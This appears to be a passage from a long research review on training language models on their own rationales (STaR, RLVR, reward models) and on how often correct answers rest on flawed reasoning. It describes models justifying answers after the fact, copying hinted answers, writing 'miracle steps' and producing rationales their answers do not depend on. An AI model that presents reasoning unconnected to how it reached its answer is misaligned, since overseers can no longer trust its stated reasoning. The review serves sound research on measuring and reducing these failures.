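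Some of STaR's rationales are plainly bad. For a question about what has happened to ships if they are in a storm and the sun comes out, the stored answer is "bottom out". The STaR model's rationale for this answer was that the sun is a source of energy.

The margin was larger when raters compared STaR's rationales with the human ones. They were 74 percent more likely to prefer STaR's (p < .001). The researchers don't read this as human-level reasoning, and they are right not to, because the human explanations came from a poor-quality crowdsourced dataset. One sentence in it, about rivers flowing through valleys, appears more than 400 times.

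The study suggests that STaR made rationales look somewhat better on questions the model could already answer. It can't show whether the share of false positives fell, because raters ranked the rationales and didn't mark them as valid or invalid. It also leaves out the questions the model solved only after training, which are probably harder on average, so false positives may be more common among them.

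### Rationalization and justification after the fact

Zelikman and colleagues describe rationalization as drawing from $p(r \mid x, y)$, the distribution of rationales $r$ given both the question $x$ and the right answer $y$. Ordinary attempts come from $p(r \mid x)$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

An ideal hinted model would write the same rationales as it would without the hint, but would favour each one according to how likely it is to lead to the right answer. ReST-EM's expectation step samples from the same distribution, so in this ideal case rationalization would only be a way to find rare successes with less sampling. It would also bring in flawed rationales that reached the right answer by luck, but no new kind of error.

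A real model with a hint in its prompt doesn't follow this formula. One CommonsenseQA question asks where the courthouse of an American town is likely to be. The options include "capital city" and "center of town", and the hint marks the second as correct. GPT-J wrote that the capital city is where a state's capital is located, and concluded that the answer was "center of town". A model that wrote this rationale without a hint would most likely have picked "capital city", so $p(y \mid x, r)$ is low and the ideal hinted model would almost never produce this rationale. GPT-J could write it anyway and then copy the marked answer.

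The researchers published ten rationalizations that GPT-J wrote before any fine-tuning, three of which give no reason for the answer. They note that some rationalizations look more like template-matching than reasoning, although they judged rationalizations to be about as good overall as unhinted rationales.

A related failure appeared when the researchers tried to keep the model good at rationalizing. GPT-J gradually got worse at using hints when they left the worked examples out of the prompt, which also let the style of the rationales drift. In some experiments they therefore left hints in part of the training data. The model seems to have learned that the final answer always matches the hint. Asked where Billy was waiting for his wife to arrive from France, it argued that an airport is a place where people wait for flights, then answered "train station", the stored answer.

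However, rationalization also sped up learning, and the model that later solved 9- and 10-digit sums had trained with it. Even when the model was shown the answer, a wrong scratchpad usually led to a wrong sum, though less reliably than without the hint. On GSM8K, GPT-J rarely used the hint. In the published version, Zelikman and colleagues report that rationalization supplied solutions to only 1.2 percent of the training problems, although the model had failed on about 70 percent of them unaided.

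The CommonsenseQA result is harder to interpret. Rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8 to 72.5 percent while supplying rationales for 8.5 percent of the training questions. The model could have learned better reasoning from those rationales. But it also saw the right answers to questions it had got wrong, and training on answers alone raised GPT-J's accuracy from 20.9 to 60.0 percent. Swapping the rationales among the same questions and answers could separate the two effects. If accuracy rose just as much, the reasoning in the rationales would not explain the gain.

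Later developers have often dropped the step. Singh and colleagues left it out, and Koh and colleagues later did the same in mathematics because it made performance meaningfully worse. A judge model like the one in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* can remove justifications whose origin is obvious, but it could also favour those whose origin is harder to detect.

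Rationalization can teach a model to justify answers after the fact, as the courthouse and Billy examples illustrate. How often this happens is unknown. The risk seems lowest where the working tightly constrains the answer, as in addition before the model learns to bypass the scratchpad. It seems highest in tasks like CommonsenseQA, where almost any sentence can come before any answer.

### Bias that helps with the answers

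Zelikman and colleagues warn that the loop will amplify any bias that helps solve a dataset. CommonsenseQA is known to contain biases, including gender bias. Zelikman and colleagues expect rationalization to increase the amplification, because the hint can draw out biased answers that the model would not have reached by itself. In the odds formula, a stereotype that matches the stored answers is a shortcut with a high pass rate.

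The researchers' own check was brief and, in their view, encouraging. On questions where gender was irrelevant, the rationales didn't seem to rely on it. For a question about where a woman could store her sunglasses, the model wrote that people store sunglasses in purses, and chose "purse". The rationale doesn't mention gender, but the word "woman" could still have influenced the choice. The researchers acknowledge that a model could choose an answer in a biased way and then write an unbiased rationale for it. Reading rationales can't rule that out. A better test would be to change "woman" to "man" and see whether the answer changes.

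Training on rationales doesn't reliably prevent such shortcuts either. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) examines models fine-tuned to give an explanation with each answer. When training data was relatively plentiful, learning to explain could make the models rely more on spurious correlations, which are cues that go with the right answer in the dataset but not in general. These models didn't train on their own outputs, so the result is only indirect evidence about STaR.

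### No count of false positives by round

Zelikman and colleagues never measured what share of the correct answers in each round came from flawed reasoning. In the published version, they acknowledge that flawed rationales with correct answers stay in the training data and may lower the model's final performance, and they suggest checking more than the final answer. Most later versions of the method didn't adopt this suggestion. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), which adds an automatic check of the steps, describes STaR and several successors as still selecting rationales mainly by their final answers.

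Koh and colleagues counted false positives, but only at one round for each comparison. They drew 100 kept rationales per method and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the wrong ones. When they changed the sampling to favour problems that the model found difficult or had rarely trained on, false positives rose by an average of 9 percent across four datasets. GPT-4o may have missed some errors or flagged sound rationales, but the increase is consistent with the higher rate that the Minerva researchers found on hard problems.

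One of the flagged rationales closely resembles attempt C. A mailman has 24 pieces of junk mail for a block with 6 houses, and the question is how many each house gets. The model misread the 6 houses as 6 blocks, but it still divided 24 by 6 and got the correct answer, 4, so the answer check kept the rationale.

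## Grade-school math: counting reasoning errors behind correct answers

Later in 2022, researchers at DeepMind ran a similar loop on GSM8K and had people mark the steps behind the model's correct answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* reports the trace error rate, the share of correct-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. The researchers compared the answer check with two other selection methods and with imitation of human solutions.

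### Three selection rules

All versions used the same pre-trained model with 70 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-J. Some runs started from the unmodified model, with five worked examples in its prompt (a few-shot start). Others started from a copy fine-tuned on the roughly 7,100 human-written solutions in the training set (an imitation start).

In each round, one of three rules selected the new training examples:

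- **Answer check.** The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. From the few-shot start, the researchers kept every solution that reached the stored answer. From the imitation start, they kept one of those at random.
- **Outcome-supervised reward model.** The model again wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers kept the one that a reward model scored highest.
- **Process-supervised reward model.** The model wrote 96 candidates for the first step only. The candidate with the highest score stayed, the model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, and so on until it gave an answer or reached 15 steps.

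The two reward models differ in their training labels. For the outcome-supervised model, every step in an attempt gets the same label, based on whether the attempt ended in the right answer. The model learns to estimate, after each step, how likely the attempt is to succeed. For the process-supervised model, people read 1,560 solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. Steps before that mistake were labeled correct and the rest incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels.

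Every run lasted five rounds, and each round fine-tuned the starting model afresh. The researchers kept the round with the lowest final-answer error on the test problems, which makes the final-answer figures look slightly better than they should. Each run also has only one trace error figure as a result, so the results can't show whether trace error rose or fell from round to round.

### What the raters found

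For each of ten trained models, two people marked solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly. With the human solution available for reference, they looked for steps that were false or that the model would have to undo to reach a correct solution. Only 21 of the 91 people who applied to do the marking passed the qualifying test.

At test time the models also wrote 96 solutions per problem. With majority voting, the researchers took the most common answer and picked a random solution that reached it. With reranking, they used a reward model's scores to choose both the answer and the solution.

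| Training | Choice at test time | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt only | majority voting | 41.5% | not measured |
| Few-shot start, answer check | majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation only | majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitation start, answer check | majority voting | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Few-shot start, answer check | outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
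| Few-shot start, outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation only | outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation start, answer check | outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation start, outcome reward model | outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation start, process reward model | process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

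The main contrast is between the second and third rows. The model trained with the answer check got almost as many problems right as the one trained to imitate people, but its trace error was 19.8 percent, compared with 11.4 percent for the imitation model. Out of 100 test problems, the answer-check model would give about 15 right answers with flawed steps, and the imitation model about 9.

The ranges in the last column are wide because the raters often disagreed. The low end counts only solutions that both raters marked as flawed, and the high end counts those that either marked. They agreed on 87 percent of solutions, but because most solutions were fine, raters marking at random at the same overall rate would have agreed on about 80 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34. Agreement was much better on the reward model's training data. The researchers think this is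 because a solution with a wrong answer usually has a clear mistake, while a flaw behind a right answer can be subtle.

The difference between 19.8 and 11.4 percent has the same direction at both ends of the range. With 200 solutions per model, it is a little over twice the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But if we count only the errors that both raters marked, there are about 16 flawed solutions against 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. The direction of the result is probably right, but its size is quite uncertain.

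### Did the loop add the flaws?

When the model started from imitation training, answer-check training lowered its final-answer error from 22.3 to 20.2 percent. Its trace error went from 11.4 to 12.1 percent, which is not a statistically significant change.

Even if the small rise in trace error were real, it might not mean that the model's reasoning got worse. Trace error covers only the problems a model gets right, and the trained model got about two more right per hundred. Those were presumably harder than average. If 38 percent of the newly solved problems had flawed solutions and nothing else changed, trace error would rise to 12.1 percent. The Minerva researchers found a rate of 30 percent on the hardest MATH problems, so 38 percent isn't implausible. And when a reward model chose the solutions at test time, the same training lowered trace error from 4.4 to 3.7 percent. Together, the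 two comparisons give no good evidence that the answer check added flaws to a model that had already learned from people.

Nobody marked the untrained model's solutions for the few-shot start, so the second row of the table could be an improvement on a much worse starting point or a decline from a better one. Earlier work reported a trace error of 14.0 percent for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, with a few-shot prompt, but that is a different model and a separate count, so it can't serve as the baseline. The experiment does show that answer-check training leaves more flawed steps behind correct answers than training on human solutions does.

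The researchers kept adding each round's solutions to the training set in the loop that began from the imitation start, but in the loop that began from the few-shot start they discarded earlier solutions. Those from the first rounds had many trace errors, and the researchers didn't want the model to imitate them. This suggests that trace error was falling, as the odds formula predicts when flawed reasoning rarely reaches the right answer. It also means that the 19.8 percent comes from a loop with some protection against old errors, so a developer who kept every solution might get a worse result.

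### What counted as an error

The researchers illustrate the problem with a solution from the few-shot model trained with the answer check. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It first multiplied 3 by 2 and correctly got 6 masks a day. It then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and gave the correct answer, 12.

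The answer and both multiplications are right, but the second sentence is nonsense. Checking only the answer doesn't train the model to write a better sentence, because the sentence has no effect on the number that follows. The flaw is milder than the one in attempt C, where the method itself was wrong. Here the model seems to have chosen the right quantities to multiply, though the explanation would not help a student or anyone else who needed it.

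This was a deliberately bad example. The researchers also published five randomly chosen solutions from the same model with correct answers and flagged steps, and these are a mixed bag:

- A shop wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The model subtracted these from 120 but added them up to 55 when the sum is 65. That left 65 crates, which it then treated as the number sold. Subtracting 65 from 120 gave 55, the right answer. Two mistakes had cancelled out.
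- A boat takes on water as its owner rows to shore. The model confused litres per foot with litres per second, slipped a decimal place, concluded that the boat had taken on 1.6 litres, and then gave 16 as its final answer, which is correct.
- In a problem about a classroom with 30 boys, the model repeated several times that there were 3 boys, then went back to 30 and got the total right.
- In a problem about the change from buying cookies, the flagged step has some stray decimals from a calculator, but the amount is right.
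- In a problem about counting fish, a rater objected to a blank line. The researchers themselves consider this solution correct.

So two of these five hardly count as flawed reasoning. Five examples are too few to correct the 19.8 percent figure, but they suggest that it includes both serious errors and clumsy presentation. The bread problem is the kind of case Chang and colleagues analyse, in which a second mistake cancels the first. The boat problem fits their warning about models that can look back at the question, since the final answer contradicts the working just above it.

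### Why a reward model made a better filter

Trace error from the few-shot start was 5.5 percent when the outcome-supervised reward model selected the training examples, compared with 12.4 percent when the answer check selected them. Both models had the same kind of help at test time, so the difference comes from training. Final-answer error was also lower with the reward model, at 13.8 percent compared with 16.6 percent. This is surprising at first, because the reward model's labels came from the same stored answers that the answer check uses and didn't mark which steps were right.

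The researchers compared the reward model's scores with human labels on a separate set of solutions. Over all steps, the model agreed with the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but only 77 percent of the time with the answer labels it was trained on. Some of that gap is unavoidable because if an attempt first goes wrong at its fifth step, the answer labels also mark the four sound steps before it as failures, and no reward model could predict the later error from those steps. But the model also agreed more with the human labels on the last step alone, where the two kinds of label differ only when a right answer follows flawed steps. The reward model was therefore at least partly recognizing these false positives.

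Their explanation is that the reward model can judge whether a step looks right more easily than it can work out the final answer internally. Attempt C, which added the number of tickets to their price and still passed the answer check, shows how this could help. The answer check looks at each attempt alone, but a reward model trained on thousands of attempts can draw on other problems, most of which the same step gets wrong. It would probably give the step a low score here too.

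This only works if bad steps usually lead to wrong answers. The researchers think they do in mathematics but warn that they may not elsewhere.

The drop from 12.4 to 5.5 percent is also uncertain, because it comes entirely from steps that one rater objected to and the other accepted. These steps may have contained real but subtle errors, or only odd wording like that in the face-mask solution. If only the errors that both raters marked count, the trace error is 2.1 percent with the answer check and 2.6 percent with the reward model, or about four solutions versus five. The evidence for using the reward model at test time is stronger. When it replaced majority voting for the imitation model, trace error fell from 11.4 to 4.4 percent, and errors that both raters marked fell from 4.8 to 0.6 percent.

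Human step labels brought no visible further gain. Starting from the imitation-trained model, trace error was 3.8 percent with the process-supervised reward model and 3.4 percent with the outcome-supervised one, a difference far too small to rank them.

### Harder problems give worse labels

An outcome-supervised reward model did less well on MATH, whose problems are much harder. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained reward models based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and used them to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. The outcome-supervised model was only slightly better than majority voting. The process-supervised model, trained on about 800,000 human labels of individual steps, was much better and picked a correct answer for 78.2 percent of the problems.

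False positives are part of the reason, because the answer check labels them correct and the reward model learns from those labels. To isolate the effect, the researchers trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of label. The first came from checking final answers. For the second, the large process-supervised model labelled a solution correct only if it classified every step as correct. The third used that model's labels for the individual steps.

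The second kind of label worked noticeably better than the first, although both give a single verdict for the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning. Step labels worked best of all, because they also mark where a wrong solution first fails. The researchers add that MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of such false positives compared with other tasks.

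On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome-supervised model became slightly worse at choosing correct solutions as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool included more wrong solutions that it scored highly. The process-supervised model did not get worse on the same pool. A developer who keeps only the top-scoring solution out of hundreds may therefore be selecting partly for wrong solutions that the filter overrates.

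Lightman and colleagues point to the amount of data to explain why step labels helped on MATH and not on GSM8K. In their experiments, step labels beat answer labels whenever both covered the same solutions, but a small set of step labels did only about as well as a large set of answer labels. The DeepMind comparison had the same imbalance, with 1,560 step-labelled solutions against 96 answer-labelled attempts at every problem. However, Lightman and colleagues didn't train the model that wrote the solutions, and they graded the chosen solutions by final answer alone. Their results therefore show how false positives damage a reward model, but not what happens to trace error when a model is repeatedly trained on the solutions that reward model chooses.

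Models trained on hard problems may also reach right answers by remembering them, which hardly arises in Sam's ticket problem. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the false positives of a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. The most common type was an algebraic move made without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by a quantity that could have been zero. In about a sixth of the cases, the model took what they call a miracle step, in which the right expression appears after working that doesn't lead to it.

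The researchers then made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 percent of those with other kinds of false positive. The researchers think the model had probably seen many of these answers in pre-training. If so, flawed working can reach the right answer very often on those problems, and checking answers would remove little of it.

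### Filters that look at the steps

Several recent methods keep the answer check and add a second filter for the reasoning. They differ in what they use to judge a step, and only some of the papers measure whether the steps that pass the filter are better.

Li and Zhang (2026), in *K-STaR*, judge rationales by how typical they are. For each question, the model first lists the facts or rules it needs, such as the rule that total pay is regular pay plus overtime. It writes five such lists and ten rationales for each list, noting which fact each step uses. The method keeps the list that most often leads to the right answer. It then scores each correct-answer rationale by

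$$r = \frac{1}{2z-1}\Big[\sum_{k}\tilde r(k) + \sum_{k\to k'}\tilde r(k\to k')\Big]$$

Here $z$ is the number of facts in the rationale, $\tilde r(k)$ measures how often fact $k$ appears in the correct-answer rationales for that question, and $\tilde r(k\to k')$ measures how often fact $k'$ follows fact $k$. Each frequency is relative to the most common fact or transition, so all scores lie between 0 and 1. The model trains on the three highest-scoring rationales.

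Filtering rationales by the frequency score as well as the answer check raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, from 57.1 to 62.7 percent. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, accuracy rose from 81.4 to 86.7 percent. These are useful gains, but Li and Zhang never measured whether the steps were correct. Their closest test was to use selected rationales as worked examples in a prompt, and those from K-STaR helped slightly more than those from rival methods.

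The missing measurement matters because flawed rationales may share a shortcut. If many do, the shortcut will look typical and score well, while sound but unusual solutions will score badly. Frequency is a good guide if each flawed rationale is flawed in a different way. The method seems to narrow what the model writes. Over five rounds on CommonsenseQA, the share of near-duplicate rationales rose from 0 to 42 percent while accuracy levelled off at 78.6 percent.

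A process-supervised reward model can do the same job. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) average its scores for the steps in each correct-answer attempt and drop the attempts with the lowest averages. To test the filter, they took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, and had Anthropic's Claude judge the reasoning. Claude found flaws in 26.3 percent of the correct-answer attempts. Dropping the lower-scoring half removed 65.9 percent of the flawed ones.

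The baseline for that figure is about 50 percent, because dropping half of the attempts at random would remove about half of the flawed ones. After filtering, flawed attempts would still make up about 18 percent of what remains. This is an improvement, but a rather modest one given that filtering would also discard half the correct solutions.

Ye and colleagues use the reward model only to filter solutions and don't reward the language model for high step scores. They worry that as the language model changes, a reward model trained in advance will score some of its unfamiliar solutions wrongly and so train it to produce more like them. The DeepMind team had partly avoided this by retraining its reward model after every round in the runs that started from few-shot prompting.

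Mang and colleagues reward the reasoning directly, using a model that grades each solution against a marking scheme written for that problem. This cut miracle steps by 71 percent. They also gave the model 1,024 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, and counted the problems it solved with sound reasoning at least once. It did so for 26.7 percent of the problems after training on answers and 62.6 percent after training with the marking schemes. Counting only right answers would have been especially misleading here because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time.

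### A before-and-after measurement

The last of these filters needs no second model. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, ask the model whether its rationale is correct, then multiply the probability it gives to the answer "true" by its confidence in the final answer. The model writes five attempts per question and trains on pairs of them to prefer the one with the higher score.

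The method uses no stored answers in the main experiments. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 84.2 to 86.8 percent on GSM8K and from 84.5 to 87.5 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A rival method that preferred the majority answer reached 85.7 and 86.0 percent, respectively.

A smaller experiment is more directly relevant to the answer check. The researchers trained the same model on ARC-Challenge with stored answers, once rewarding only right answers and once also rewarding confidence in the reasoning. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to judge whether the reasoning was correct.

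| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ARC-Challenge | Right answers | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.5% | 79.2% |
| Reward for right answers | 87.4% | 73.6% |
| Reward for right answers and confident reasoning | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Rewarding right answers improved accuracy but seems to have made the reasoning worse. Assuming that correct reasoning always led to a right answer, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning rose from about 6 to 16 percent. With confidence added to the reward, the share was about 7 percent. The DeepMind experiment lacks this before-and-after comparison for its few-shot start.

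Jang and colleagues traced the change to the trained model's habit of going through every option and explaining why each was right or wrong. Asked when water freezes, it correctly chose 0°C but also claimed that 32 degrees is the boiling point in Fahrenheit. The habit may well help the model choose the right option, in which case the reward favours it even though it also produces false remarks. A longer rationale also has more room for mistakes, so it can fail the judge even if the part that supports the answer is as good as before.

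These results call for caution because the judge was another language model and the researchers did no human evaluation. The first row also comes from a different part of their experiments than the other two. On GSM8K, their figures for correct reasoning are almost identical to those for right answers, so they provide no evidence about false positives in grade-school mathematics. The answer check is also likely to be weakest on a multiple-choice test, because a model can pick the right option while saying false things about the other three.

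## Two opposing results on whether rewarding answers improves reasoning

Much of the recent evidence on answer checks comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer. RLVR uses the same check as expert iteration, but it updates the model continuously instead of in a few large rounds, and it also learns from failures. In GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. In the ticket problem, attempts A and C would get +1, and B and D would get −1. Expert iteration ignores attempt D, which used the right method but made an error in the last subtraction. GRPO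 makes D less likely, and it still rewards C as much as A, even though C added the number of tickets to their price.

Two papers reach what look like opposite conclusions about how this affects reasoning.

### The argument that rewarding answers favours sound reasoning

A model trained with RLVR usually solves more problems in one attempt (pass@1) than its base model. But if both models get hundreds of attempts and one success is enough (pass@N), the base model often matches or overtakes the trained one. Yue and colleagues documented this across many open models in 2025. They suggested that the base model already had all the correct reasoning paths and that RLVR only helped it find them sooner. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes the pattern as a real loss, in which training moves the model away from rare correct solutions it could reach before.

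Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that many of the base model's extra successes are false positives. In one example, the base model wrote a Python program that solved the wrong equation, then simply stated that the program's output was 259, the right answer.

They also prove a theorem about GRPO with large groups of attempts. In the notation used earlier, $s$ is the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and sound and flawed reasoning reach the right answer with probabilities $a$ and $g$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected advantages are

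$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-s)(a-g)}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat A \mid \text{flawed}] = \frac{-s\,(a-g)}{\sigma}$$

If $a$ is larger than $g$, sound reasoning has a positive expected advantage and flawed reasoning a negative one, so training makes sound reasoning more common. In the earlier example of guessing among five options ($s = 0.6$, $a = 0.9$, $g = 0.2$), the expected advantages are about +0.58 for sound reasoning and −0.87 for flawed reasoning. In the shortcut example ($s = 0.95$, $g = 0.98$), the signs are reversed, with advantages of about −0.01 and +0.26.

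This is the same condition as in the odds formula, so the theorem depends on the assumption that $a$ exceeds $g$. Wen and colleagues justify this assumption by saying that pre-training gives models strong logical priors, but they don't measure either number. They acknowledge that a bias from pre-training could lead to right answers by coincidence, and that training might then reinforce the bias. They also expect the gap between $a$ and $g$ to widen during training, but this isn't part of the proof, and $g$ rose in the broken-checker experiments of Egashira and colleagues.

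The proof doesn't depend on what "sound" means, either. The researchers also apply it to length: if long rationales reach the right answer more often than short ones, training makes rationales longer. The proof only concerns averages. In the guessing example, a flawed attempt that passes the check gets the same advantage as a sound one that passes, about +0.78, so flawed reasoning becomes rarer in that example only because it fails more often.

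### Counting right answers only when the steps are right

To test their explanation, Wen and colleagues introduced CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", another name for a rationale. It is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts has both a right answer and correct reasoning. If the model makes $G$ attempts at a problem and $D$ of them meet both conditions, the estimate is

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

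Ordinary pass@K uses the same formula with the number of right answers in place of $D$. Suppose a model gets 5 right answers in 100 attempts, only one of them with correct reasoning. Its pass@10 is about 42 percent, but its CoT-Pass@10 is 10 percent.

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team had made by training that base model with RLVR on mathematics problems. They used five benchmarks and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each rationale three times, and the researchers compared three rules for accepting it: at least one approval, a majority, or all three.

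The base model caught up on pass@K, as in earlier work, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every $K$ on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. AIME suits this comparison because its answers are whole numbers, which are easy to guess correctly in 1,024 attempts.

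The other benchmarks gave weaker results. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model already solved the problems correctly within a few attempts, so the trained model had little room to do better. On a set with many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement, perhaps because it had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

Wen and colleagues also report more direct evidence on false positives, from a separate run that repeated the RLVR recipe from the same base model. The judge read attempts throughout training. By its count, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose steadily, so the false-positive rate fell, both on questions that the base model had solved at least once in 64 attempts and on those it had never solved. Improvement on AIME 2024 was visible within 20 training steps.

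The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell slowly, though. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. GRPO may be part of the reason. When every attempt in a group is right, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to training, even if the rationales are still flawed.

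### A flat trend on the same problems, and what judges miss

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result on the same training problems in *FAPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a smaller model specialized in mathematics, and used Qwen3-32B as the judge. Accuracy rose steadily, but about 30 percent of right answers had flawed reasoning throughout training, so the number of such answers grew along with accuracy.

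Reasoning may have improved somewhat even though the share stayed flat, because the newly solved problems were probably harder, and Ding and colleagues found that flawed reasoning was much more common behind right answers to problems the model rarely solved. There is also evidence that the remaining flaws did harm. When the researchers penalized flawed right answers as if they were wrong, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first but ended higher. They conclude that lucky successes help a weak model get started but hold it back later.

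The two runs differ in both the model and the judge, so it is hard to say whether a falling or a flat rate is more typical. When Ding and colleagues tested several judges on right answers with known labels, many caught most of the flawed solutions but also flagged a lot of sound ones, often for trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction. If a judge marks down untidy writing, a model that learns to write more tidily will seem to reason better.

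In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, then used GPT-4o to look for errors in its steps. By this measure, the training made the steps more coherent. But GPT-4o's labels matched human ones only 57.8 percent of the time. The test set had 100 responses with errors, 25 for each of four types, and 100 without, so a judge that never found an error would have scored 50 percent. Samineni and colleagues also warn that steps can be coherent without forming a valid solution.

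Wen and colleagues reduced random errors by running their judge three times. This doesn't help much when the mathematics is beyond the judge's ability, because it will probably miss the same flaw every time. They also checked some judgments by hand. The examples they published are all base model solutions that the judge had faulted, so they support the claim that the base model's successes were often lucky but don't show how often the judge overlooked mistakes in the trained model's solutions. People would also find this difficult to check, as the low agreement between DeepMind's human raters suggests.

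### Rationales that the answer may not depend on

This kind of judge also can't detect whether the model used the steps it wrote. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues introduce two measures for this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

**Causal importance of reasoning (CIR)** measures how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. The researchers cut the rationale off after each token and make the model answer immediately. If $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after $k$ tokens and $p_T$ is its probability after the full rationale of $T$ tokens, then

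$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k \,\|\, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives its answer a 95 percent probability before it writes anything, and that probability stays the same throughout, its CIR is zero.

**Sufficiency of reasoning (SR)** measures whether a reader could recover the answer from the rationale. The researchers delete the answer from the text and have GPT-4o-mini follow the remaining steps twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

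Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train small instruction-tuned models on 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzle, including geometry, matrix operations and miniature sudokus. They chose puzzles that Qwen2.5-3B could sometimes solve before training. For this model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. So RLVR doesn't reliably improve either measure, though it lowered each on fewer than half of the tasks. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, meaning that cutting the rationale short hardly changed the answer.

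Some of the final rationales are almost empty. For a sudoku, the model just restated the rules, writing that it would make sure each row, column and block contained every digit once. On another number puzzle, a Llama model ended up copying the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its instructions.

The explanation seems to be that the models could learn many of these tasks without written reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained models with the same method but made them answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models did about 5 percentage points better on average than the models that wrote rationales. On tasks where at least one measure had ended high, the models that wrote rationales did 18 points better. So written reasoning helped on some tasks, and the two measures were fairly good indicators of which ones.

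Two remedies worked. On eight of the low-scoring tasks, the researchers fine-tuned the model before RLVR on rationales from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. Fine-tuning on 64 examples raised CIR after RLVR from 0.05 to about 0.4, and SR from less than 0.1 to about 0.65. Larger sets of examples also raised accuracy. The other remedy added CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same.

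However, higher scores don't guarantee that the reasoning steps are true. One puzzle asks for the smallest number of swaps that makes a string of ones and zeros alternate. A model trained with the SR reward calculated that two possible patterns would each need 10 swaps, then gave the minimum as −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps".

### Whether the results conflict

The papers measure different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) similarly separates whether a step is valid from whether it is useful. The table gives the scores one would expect for four rationales in the ticket problem.

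| Rationale | Wen and colleagues' judge | SR | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A, used to find the answer | correct | high | high |
| Attempt A, written after the model has settled on 3 | correct | high | low |
| Attempt C, used to find the answer | flawed | high | high |
| "I will add up the costs and subtract them from the note", written after the model has settled on 3 | incomplete | low | low |

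The measures overlap for empty rationales, because Wen and colleagues told their judge to look for missing steps. They differ in the second and third rows, because a correct rationale can have no effect on the answer, and a flawed one can determine the answer and be easy to follow.

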